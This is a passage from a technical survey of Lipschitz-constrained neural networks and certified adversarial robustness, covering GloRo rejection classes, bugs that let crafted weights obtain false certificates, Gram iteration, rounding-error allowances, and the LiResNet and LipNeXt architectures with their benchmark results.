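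Their explanation is that the product of the norms limits how often a function can change direction. For a ReLU network in L∞, they add up all the changes in slope along a line and the size of the slope at each end, and prove that the total can't exceed twice the product. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4 and the product must be at least 2. A zigzag with n turns and slopes of 1 and −1 needs a product of at least n + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. With nine turns, a certificate based on the product would therefore be at least ten times too small.

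Huster and colleagues showed that a Lipschitz limit itself leaves plenty of room for robust classification. They measured how far each CIFAR-10 image is from the nearest image of another class, and for 95% of images the distance is at least 4.58 in L2 or 0.392 in L∞. A function with a small enough Lipschitz constant could separate these images with certified radii of half those distances, or 2.29 and 0.196. The L∞ radius is about six times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Their construction measures the distance to stored examples, so it would probably generalise badly. They also showed that bounding two layers together gives the correct constant of 1 for |x|, although this bound becomes loose for functions with more turns.

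Béthune and colleagues replied that a Lipschitz limit doesn't restrict which label a network can assign to each input. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing its logits by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that assigns the same labels. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy. The limit therefore doesn't rule out high clean accuracy, but dividing the logits also shrinks the margins, so the certificates are no better. Certified robustness requires large margins as well as correct labels, and the choice of activation and architecture still affects those margins.

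The restriction is much more severe in L∞, where a layer is 1-Lipschitz only if the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1. Suppose a network must decide whether at least one of d pixels is white. An all-black image and an image with one white pixel differ by 1 in L∞, so an ideal classifier could tolerate a change of up to ½ in every pixel. But if a unit's absolute weights on the d pixels add up to at most 1, at least one of them is 1/d or less, so turning that pixel white barely affects the unit.

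Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that extra layers don't solve this problem. On a set of such images, no network with constrained weights and an activation that acts on one unit at a time can certify every image at a radius above 1/(2d). For images with d = 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. These networks also can't approximate the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 with an error below ½ − 1/(2d), which is hardly better than always answering ½.

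Networks can avoid this limit if their units compare inputs instead of only adding them up. MaxMin compares values in pairs, but Zhang and colleagues proved that some functions of d inputs then need a number of layers proportional to d. Two layers are enough to represent any yes-or-no rule on black-and-white pixels if each unit outputs the L∞ distance between its input and a stored vector. Zhang and colleagues' SortNet generalises both designs by sorting a unit's inputs before weighting them. To avoid sorting during training, it uses weights that shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next and estimates the result by random sampling. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it achieved better certified accuracy than the previous best method and trained 22 times faster.

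The L2 networks in the two tables offer little protection against L∞ attacks. If an attacker may change every entry of a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 36/255 covers changes of only about 0.65/255 per entry, less than a twelfth of the usual L∞ limit.

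## GloRo networks, where the Lipschitz bound decides what to reject

A network with a known Lipschitz constant has a certified radius for every prediction, but some of those radii are smaller than the perturbations a designer wants to withstand. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced a rejection class for these cases. Its GloRo networks output ⊥, meaning "no valid label", whenever the Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee that the prediction is stable within ε. A GloRo network calculates the logit of ⊥ from its other logits, whereas earlier networks with a rejection class learned from examples which inputs to reject.

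### The computed logit

Let yᵢ be the logit of class i, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on that logit's Lipschitz constant. If class j has the highest logit, then

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε]

Kᵢε is the most that rival i's logit can rise when the input moves by ε, and Kⱼε is the most that the winner's logit can fall. The logit of ⊥ is therefore the strongest rival's logit plus the most it could gain on the winner's.

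Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and every class has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At ε = 0.5, the second class gives 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 and the third gives 2, so ⊥ has a logit of 4 and the network still predicts the first class. The logit of ⊥ reaches 5 at ε = 1, and the network rejects the image at any larger ε. At ε = 1.2, for example, ⊥ has a logit of 3 + 2 × 1.2 = 5.4.

If the network answers with an ordinary class j, changing the image by ε or less cannot switch the answer to another ordinary class, though it may switch it to ⊥. The network answers j only when yⱼ is larger than yᵢ + Kᵢε + Kⱼε for every other ordinary class i. After the change, the logit for j is at least yⱼ − Kⱼε and the logit for i is at most yᵢ + Kᵢε, so the logit for j is still larger.

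The same rule protects accepted images against changes of up to 2ε, if we count rejecting the altered image as a success. As in Tramèr's theorem, two accepted images with different labels can't be within 2ε of each other, because their midpoint would need both labels. An attacker could get past a learned rejection class by making small changes that lower its logit, but here the only way to lower ⊥ relative to the top class is to increase that class's lead over the others.

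Adding Kᵢ and Kⱼ assumes that one logit can rise at its maximum rate while the other falls at its own, which may be impossible. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between the two logits directly. Suppose the earlier layers have a combined constant of 1 and the last layer's weights are (1, 0) for the winner and (0.8, 0.6) for the runner-up. Each logit has a constant of 1, so the sum is 2. But the difference between the logits has weights (0.2, −0.6), whose length is only 0.63. At ε = 1.2, the runner-up's value is then 3 + 0.76 = 3.76 instead of 5.4. The third class's value is at most 3.4, so the network accepts the image it rejected before.

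### Why ordinary training lowers the bound

Since ⊥ is never the correct answer for a training image, Leino and colleagues give it a zero in each image's target and train with an ordinary classification loss. The network can then reach a low loss only by giving the correct class a higher logit than every other class and ⊥.

In the example with ε = 1.2, softmax over 5, 3, 1 and 5.4 gives the first class a probability of 0.38, so the loss is 0.97 if that class is correct. Halving the constants to 0.5 lowers ⊥ to 4.2 and the loss to 0.47 without changing the three ordinary logits. The constants depend on the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them in the same step that improves the classification.

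Scaling up all the logits doesn't stop an image from being rejected. If the last layer's weights grow tenfold, the logits become 50, 30 and 10, but the Lipschitz constants also grow tenfold, so ⊥ rises to 54 and the loss rises to about 4. Training therefore has to increase the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant, and the constant need not fall to 1.

Lipschitz-margin training, a closely related method from Tsuzuku and colleagues, raises every wrong logit during training, including those of classes whose boundaries are far away, while GloRo adds a single logit set by the competing class closest to overtaking the predicted one. Leino and colleagues also obtained better results with a loss that rewards correct labels and penalises the difference between the network's probabilities with and without ⊥. A parameter λ balances the two terms.

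Leino and colleagues compute the Lipschitz constants by multiplying the layers' spectral norms. They estimate each norm with power iteration, rescaling the vector to length 1 after each step. For their CIFAR-10 network, they ran five steps per weight update. That can be enough during training because the weights change little between updates, so each estimate can start from the previous vector. After training, the weights are fixed, so the constants can be computed once, with a longer run for each layer, and reused for every later image.

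### Results

The main networks used MaxMin activations. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table's clean accuracy ignores ⊥, and its attack is projected gradient descent. Of the two older certified methods, one uses a convex approximation of the network and the other uses local Lipschitz bounds. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, so its certificates hold only with high probability.

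| Dataset | L2 limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Better of two older methods, certified | Randomized smoothing, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 47.9% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 16.9% |

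Much of the gain over the older methods came from the activation. With ReLU, which both older methods used, GloRo's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.0%, about the same as the older methods' 51.3%. On Tiny ImageNet it was 15.6%, well below their 20.1%. GloRo with ReLU clearly led only on MNIST at the larger radius, with 51.9% against 47.9%. BCOP and Cayley orthogonal layers had reached 58.7% and 59.1% on CIFAR-10 in their own papers, though with different architectures. A penalty built into the output can therefore do about as well as exact constraints on each layer.

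GloRo's clearest advantage was speed. It certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while the local-bound method took 5.8 seconds, the convex method about 42 minutes and randomized smoothing more than ten hours. Smoothing is slow because it may need up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Training a GloRo network took 6.9 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary network and 47.5 for the local-bound method. GloRo needed four times as many passes as the local-bound method, but it still finished in about an hour and a half, while the local-bound method took more than two and a half hours.

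On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.8, compared with about 12 million for a network with ordinary training. For an image to be certified at a radius of 36/255, the winning logit must exceed the others by about 2.2 in the GloRo network and by about 1.7 million in the ordinary one.

Leino and colleagues tested how loose the bound of 15.8 was by searching for the two images between which the margin changed fastest. They found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Using 11.0 in the certificates would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, the most a tighter global bound could achieve for this network. The steepest slopes they found within ε of individual test images averaged only 3.7, so local bounds might certify more images.

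They also proved that, for any finite set of images, a global bound can in principle do as well as local ones. If a classifier is stable within ε of every image in the set, images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and a 1-Lipschitz score based on distances to the stored images can certify them all. Like Huster and colleagues' construction, this proof doesn't show that training can find a function that works on new images.

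### What the network rejects

When the network can output ⊥, it correctly labels only 58.4% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The other 18.6 points of its clean accuracy are correct predictions that it rejects because it can't certify them. On Tiny ImageNet it rejects 63.9% of test images.

An attacker can also cause rejections on purpose. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such attacks on leading certified defences. In the earlier example with ε = 0.5, the winner leads the runner-up by 2, and the network accepts the image as long as this lead stays above 1. A change of size 0.5 can reduce the lead by 1, so a larger change may make the network reject the image. To guarantee that no change of size ε can cause a rejection, the designer has to certify the original image at 2ε, a test that fewer images will pass.

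Some rejections occur because classes overlap. A satellite image of a road crossing a river could reasonably carry either label, and a small change may decide which one the network picks. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) therefore lets the network certify a set of up to K labels. The network accepts an image if, for some k up to K, no change within ε can alter which k classes have the highest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 4.8 and 1, each has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and ε = 0.5, so certification requires a lead of 1. An ordinary GloRo network rejects the image because the top class leads by only 0.2. The relaxed version accepts it with a set of two labels because both lead the third class by at least 3.8.

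On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, allowing up to three labels per image reduced rejections from 20.4% to 7.3% and raised certified accuracy from 74.9% to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, allowing up to five reduced rejections from 63.9% to 44.7% and raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 27.7%. The accuracy gains partly reflect an easier test, because the correct label only has to appear somewhere in the set. If the network can certify sets of several sizes for one image, the score uses the largest.

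A stricter version specifies which labels may share a set. CIFAR-100's classes are divided into twenty groups of related classes. When every set had to stay within one group, certified accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 28.1% for ordinary GloRo and 36.0% for unrestricted sets of up to five labels.

### Flaws in the reference code

The stability proof assumes that the program calculates the constants and the ⊥ logit correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in Leino and colleagues' published code, each of which could produce false certificates.

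The most damaging flaw was in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when rescaling the vector, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length. This made no practical difference for ordinary weights, but for very small ones the added number was larger than the length. The vector then shrank at every step, and the code underestimated the norm.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without any robustness training. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. With ReLU, these changes cancel out, so the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. The code, however, calculated a tiny constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, a radius at which a real GloRo network had reached 62.8%. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of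 the test images that the code had certified. Anyone could publish such a model online, and the standard tool would certify it as robust.

The second flaw was that, when calculating ⊥, the code left out every class whose logit equalled the winner's, instead of only the winning class. If all the logits are equal, no classes remain to compare, so ⊥ gets a logit of minus infinity and the code certifies the image at any radius, even though the image lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker with the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third flaw was that extremely small weights, around 10⁻³⁸, made the calculated constant round to zero, so the code certified everything.

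### Why power iteration errs on the unsafe side

Even correct code for power iteration can produce false certificates, because its estimates approach the norm from below, and the error can be hard to notice. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 1 and 9,999 singular values of 0.9, and the starting vector has equal parts in all 10,000 directions. The estimate is 0.901 after ten steps, 0.933 after twenty and 0.997 after thirty. It barely moves at first because the direction with singular value 1 makes up so little of the vector. Leino and colleagues ran their final estimates to a tolerance of 0.00001. A rule that stops when the estimate changes by less than that would stop after two steps, with the norm still 10% too low. Their vectors would usually start much closer to the right direction, because they carried these vectors over from training. But a vector that starts at right angles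 to that direction may never converge to it.

*How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) found that, for a standard Lipschitz architecture, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% in the norm estimate takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, and an error of at most 1% may take 10,000. It also constructs weight matrices that keep the estimate too low for a long time. In an eight-layer network, underestimating every layer's norm by 1% makes the certified radius about 8% too large, and underestimating each by 10% makes the radius 2.3 times its correct value.

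The remedy is a method that approaches the norm from above. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, replace the weight matrix W itself at each step:

M₀ = W, Mₙ₊₁ = MₙᵀMₙ

Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest one. Taking the Frobenius norm of Mₙ and then n square roots therefore gives an upper bound on the norm of W. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the bound tightens quickly. For the matrix with 9,999 singular values of 0.9, it starts at 90 and falls to 9.0, 2.85, 1.60, 1.20, 1.04 and 1.0001. Stopping early gives a certificate that is too cautious but still valid. But each step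 multiplies whole matrices, so it takes much more computation than a step of power iteration.

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration in a new certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The certifier works with exact fractions, rounds them to keep the numbers manageable, and adds the resulting error to the bound. They tested it on fully connected ReLU networks trained with GloRo's method. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, while GloRo's original code certified 95.76%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141, the figures were 46.12% and 46.42%. The original code was therefore nearly right for networks that nobody had tampered with. Calculating the Lipschitz constants with exact arithmetic took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each image then took only about 8 milliseconds.

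### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof treats the network's outputs as exact real numbers, but actual networks round after every operation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, with a success rate of 15% on an MNIST network under the weaker of its two threat models. Murray (2026) asked in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* whether a global Lipschitz bound is loose enough to absorb such errors.

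For the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had trained, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to the offset of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The Lipschitz constants don't depend on offsets, so the certificates hardly changed, but subtracting one huge number from another introduced large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within ε that the network classified differently. The same change on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

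A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead adds a separate allowance for rounding:

margin > L · ε + the largest possible rounding error in the margin

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and the allowance covers every input within ε of the original. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates found earlier. It also runs the Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's constants from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

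For networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding allowance reduced certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. The allowance grows with the norm of the whole input, while L · ε grows only with the perturbation, and CIFAR-10 images have very large norms compared with a perturbation of 0.141. Measuring the actual rounding errors against a 64-bit copy of the network raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.52%. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic made the allowance so small that no certificates were lost.

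## LipNeXt and Lipschitz networks at ImageNet scale

Ordinary image classifiers usually become more accurate as they grow, but for years certified networks gained little from size. On CIFAR-10, a LOT network with 18 million parameters reached 64.3% certified accuracy at 36/255, and an SLL network with 236 million reached 64.8%. The 2026 paper *LipNeXt* introduced a certified network with up to two billion parameters and reported that most earlier ones had 32 million or fewer.

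Memory was one obstacle, since networks with Cayley, BCOP or SOC layers don't easily fit when the inputs are photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that extra depth didn't help GloRo networks trained on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy of a plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with six blocks to 59.2% with twelve, and training failed with eighteen. A conventional residual network stayed at about 60% at all three depths.

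### The first ImageNet certificates

For a conventional residual network, the usual Lipschitz bound can double with every block, reaching 4,096 after twelve. The bound is exact only if a block's input and the output its layers add to that input can change in the same direction, which is unlikely because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the two changes are always perpendicular and equally long, each block lengthens a change in its input by a factor of only √2, and twelve blocks lengthen it by a factor of 64.

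Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing the layers inside each block to a single convolution and moving the activation outside the block. The block x + Conv(x) is then a convolution too, with 1 added to the weight that connects each pixel and channel to itself, so power iteration can estimate the norm of the whole block. With this design, called LiResNet, certified accuracy rose slightly with depth, from 65.5% with six blocks to 66.6% with eighteen.

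They also changed GloRo's loss, which pushes back only the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one. With many classes, the closest rival keeps changing. Early in training, it differed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their loss, EMMA, pushes back all the wrong classes at once:

loss = −log( e^(f_y) / Σᵢ e^(fᵢ + εᵢKᵢ) )

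Here f_y is the correct logit, Kᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between class i and the correct class, and εᵢ is the radius the network can already certify against class i, clipped to between 0 and the target ε. For example, if the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the first class is correct, both gaps have a constant of 2, and ε is 1.2, the network can certify a radius of 1 against the second class and 2 against the third, which is capped at 1.2. EMMA therefore raises their logits by 2 × 1 and 2 × 1.2, to 5 and 3.4. The change improved certified accuracy by 1.5 points on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

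On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. These were the first deterministic certificates on the full dataset. Researchers had reported higher certified accuracy at the same radius with randomized smoothing, but that method gives false certificates at a rate of around 0.1%. It is also so slow that researchers usually test it on only 1% of the validation images, whereas Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 with LiResNet in less than a minute.

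The radius is tiny for images of this size, though. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 150,528 entries of a 224 × 224 colour image moves each entry by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

During training, parameterized layers convert free parameters into weights that satisfy the Lipschitz constraint, and the gradient has to pass back through this conversion. LipNeXt avoids the conversion by starting with orthogonal weight matrices and using an optimiser that moves each one directly to another orthogonal matrix. This is called manifold optimisation because the orthogonal matrices form a smooth curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices.

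An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and so leaves the surface. For a weight matrix X with gradient G and learning rate η, manifold optimisation instead computes

A = −η · (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2
X ← X · exp(A)

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too. LipNeXt combines this update with Adam, a standard optimiser that averages gradients over recent steps and rescales them.

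Computing the exponential of a large matrix at every step would take too long. But large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, which make A small as well, so the first few terms of the series are accurate enough. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms from A's Frobenius norm:

| Norm of A | Approximation to exp(A) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | The same, plus A³/6 |
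| 0.25 to 1 | The same, plus A³/6 + A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | The full exponential |

For example, suppose A = [[0, −0.03], [0.03, 0]], which has a norm of about 0.042. Stopping at I + A would lengthen every vector by 0.045%. Adding A²/2 reduces the error to about 0.00001%, but 10,000 steps of this size would still lengthen vectors by 0.1%. The error from stopping at I + A always makes the matrix too large, which is the unsafe direction for a certificate.

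LipNeXt therefore corrects each matrix after every pass through the training data. It decomposes X into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the singular values, and replaces X with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to X. The decomposition is slow, but it runs only once per pass, so the added time is acceptable.

A second stabilising step adapts an existing method called Lookahead. Every K steps, the optimiser returns to the matrix it had K steps earlier and moves half as far as it did the first time. The average of the old and new matrices would not lie on the surface, so the optimiser adds up the K matrices A, halves the sum and takes one exponential step. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2% with both stabilising steps, 72.3% without the correction after each pass and 72.4% without Lookahead.

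### Shifts in place of convolutions

This optimiser works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that updates a convolution's filter while keeping the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt has no convolutions and instead combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one pixel horizontally or vertically.

A theorem in *LipNeXt* motivates this choice. According to the theorem, if a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the distance between every pair of images, its filter must have exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution can therefore only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign.

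In one dimension, a filter that preserves distances must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a filter has at least two non-zero entries, the first equal to a and the last equal to b, a copy can be shifted just far enough that only a and b overlap. The dot product is then ab, which isn't zero, so the filter can't preserve distances.

The proof works only if the image is wide enough to stop the copies from overlapping around the other side. For a filter three pixels wide, the image must be at least five pixels wide. The published theorem omits this condition and is false without it. On a ring of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances but is not a shift. The mistake doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, which rely only on the simpler fact that shifts preserve distances.

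One LipNeXt block computes

Y = Rᵀ · S(R(X + p))
Z = σ(MY + b)

R and M are learned orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel. S moves one-sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leaves the other three-quarters in place. R lets each block learn which combinations of channels to move. The vector b contains the usual offsets, and p is a learned number for each position that gives later layers information about where a pixel came from. Adding b and p doesn't change distances between images, because both are the same for every image. Information travels one pixel per block, as it would through a stack of 3 × 3 convolutions.

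Removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 67.4%, perhaps because this removed information about where features had been. Removing p reduced it to 72.1%. Filling the edges with zeros instead of wrapping them around gave 72.6% with p and 72.4% without.

The activation σ, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. When β is ½, it can reproduce MaxMin with suitable rotations before and after it. For the pair (3, 5), the first rotation gives (−2, 8)/√2, the absolute value changes this to (2, 8)/√2, and the reverse rotation gives (5, 3). Orthogonal layers can learn such rotations, so β-Abs loses no expressive power relative to MaxMin and doesn't need to compare pairs of channels. Certified accuracy was highest at β = ¾, where it reached 73.2%, compared with 72.7% for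 MaxMin and 72.5% when every channel went through the absolute value.

### Results on small images

LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the strongest earlier network at radius 36/255. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each L2 radius, and "generated" marks networks that also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network and parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
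|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million, generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
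| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million, generated | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt, 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-100, so much of its overall lead comes from being larger. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Among networks trained without generated images, the older AOL and SLL networks still had the highest certified accuracy at 108/255.

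Growing LipNeXt further without more training images lowered its certified accuracy. This is robust overfitting, in which a network gains large margins on its training images but not on new ones. Adding generated images improved the 512-million-parameter network at every radius. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.4 points ahead of BRONet with generated images on CIFAR-10, where BRONet reached 78.3%, and 6.1 points ahead on CIFAR-100, where BRONet reached 49.1%.

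### Two billion parameters on ImageNet

On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* also reports results at a radius of 1, which is common in work on randomized smoothing. It uses separate networks for the two radii, each trained with a target of 1.5 times the test radius. The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Times are in minutes per pass through the training data on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. The largest network used two such machines, so its time is adjusted to be comparable.

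| Network and parameters | Minutes per pass | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, 86 million, generated | – | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

(The original LiResNet paper gives its ImageNet network 86 million parameters, not 51 million.)

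At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt beat BRONet by 3.6 points when neither used generated images. But BRONet with generated images came within half a point of that LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's advantage is much clearer at a radius of 1, where it raised certified accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4% and more than doubled clean accuracy.

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt also completed a pass faster than the much smaller BRONet, partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes little memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. LiResNet's numbers sometimes overflowed in this format, so it had to train in 32-bit arithmetic. However, rounding can make a nominally orthogonal matrix slightly too large. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training and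 certification. Its certificates have not been checked in the way that exposed false certificates in GloRo's code.

The experiments on LipNeXt's size used networks trained on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and certified at a radius of 1. With 32 blocks, widening the layers from 1,024 to 4,096 channels increased the parameters sixteenfold, from 64 million to one billion. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points for each doubling of the parameters, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped less. At 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but quadrupling the depth again added only 0.6 points. Among networks with one billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

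### The need for more images

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on parts of the dataset, making more passes through the smaller parts to keep total computation the same. Adding computation alone helped much less. With long enough training, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, which fits LipNeXt's success without convolutions.

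Prach and Lampert also showed that 1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity to fit existing datasets. After 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10's training images without data augmentation, a fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on those images, even at a radius of 1, but did far worse on test images. LipNeXt's gains from size on ImageNet are consistent with this result, because Prach and Lampert expected larger networks to help as datasets grew, and ImageNet has many more images than CIFAR-10.

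Their explanation is that ordinary networks use faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase. When they removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network could correctly classify about 85% of test images from what was left. A robust network has to rely on stronger patterns, which may take many more examples to learn.

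A constructed example shows how large the difference can be. Each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate encodes the label with a tiny magnitude. An ordinary classifier can read that coordinate, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. With 50,000 training examples and d = 23, the examples cover at most 1.2% of the table's 4.2 million entries. Guessing the rest gives a robust accuracy of at most 50.6%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

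Generated images are an imperfect substitute for new data. They raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 66.9% to 70.1%. For BRONet, Lai and colleagues added four million generated images to the 50,000 training images, which is more than six doublings. At 5 points per doubling, the gain would be over 30 points, but it was 7.7. Prach and Lampert found that their networks kept improving with generated images. Still, the gain per doubling must shrink as accuracy rises, and images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 probably contain less new information than real photographs.

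### The gap to empirical robustness

Adversarially trained networks still have much higher accuracy under attack than LipNeXt's certified accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 73.71% under attack for the RobustBench leader in April 2026. On CIFAR-100, the transformer reached 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the RobustBench leader.

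These L∞ results are not comparable with LipNeXt's L2 certificates, which even at a radius of 108/255 allow only about 2/255 of change per entry when every entry changes equally. The transformer's 86.06% accuracy under attack at an L2 limit of 0.5 is a closer comparison. LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 30 points lower, at 55.8%, for a slightly smaller radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

Loose certificates may account for some of that 30-point gap. The certified accuracy of GloRo's CIFAR-10 network was 11 points below its accuracy under attack. If LipNeXt's certificates are about as loose, most of the gap reflects a real difference in robustness.

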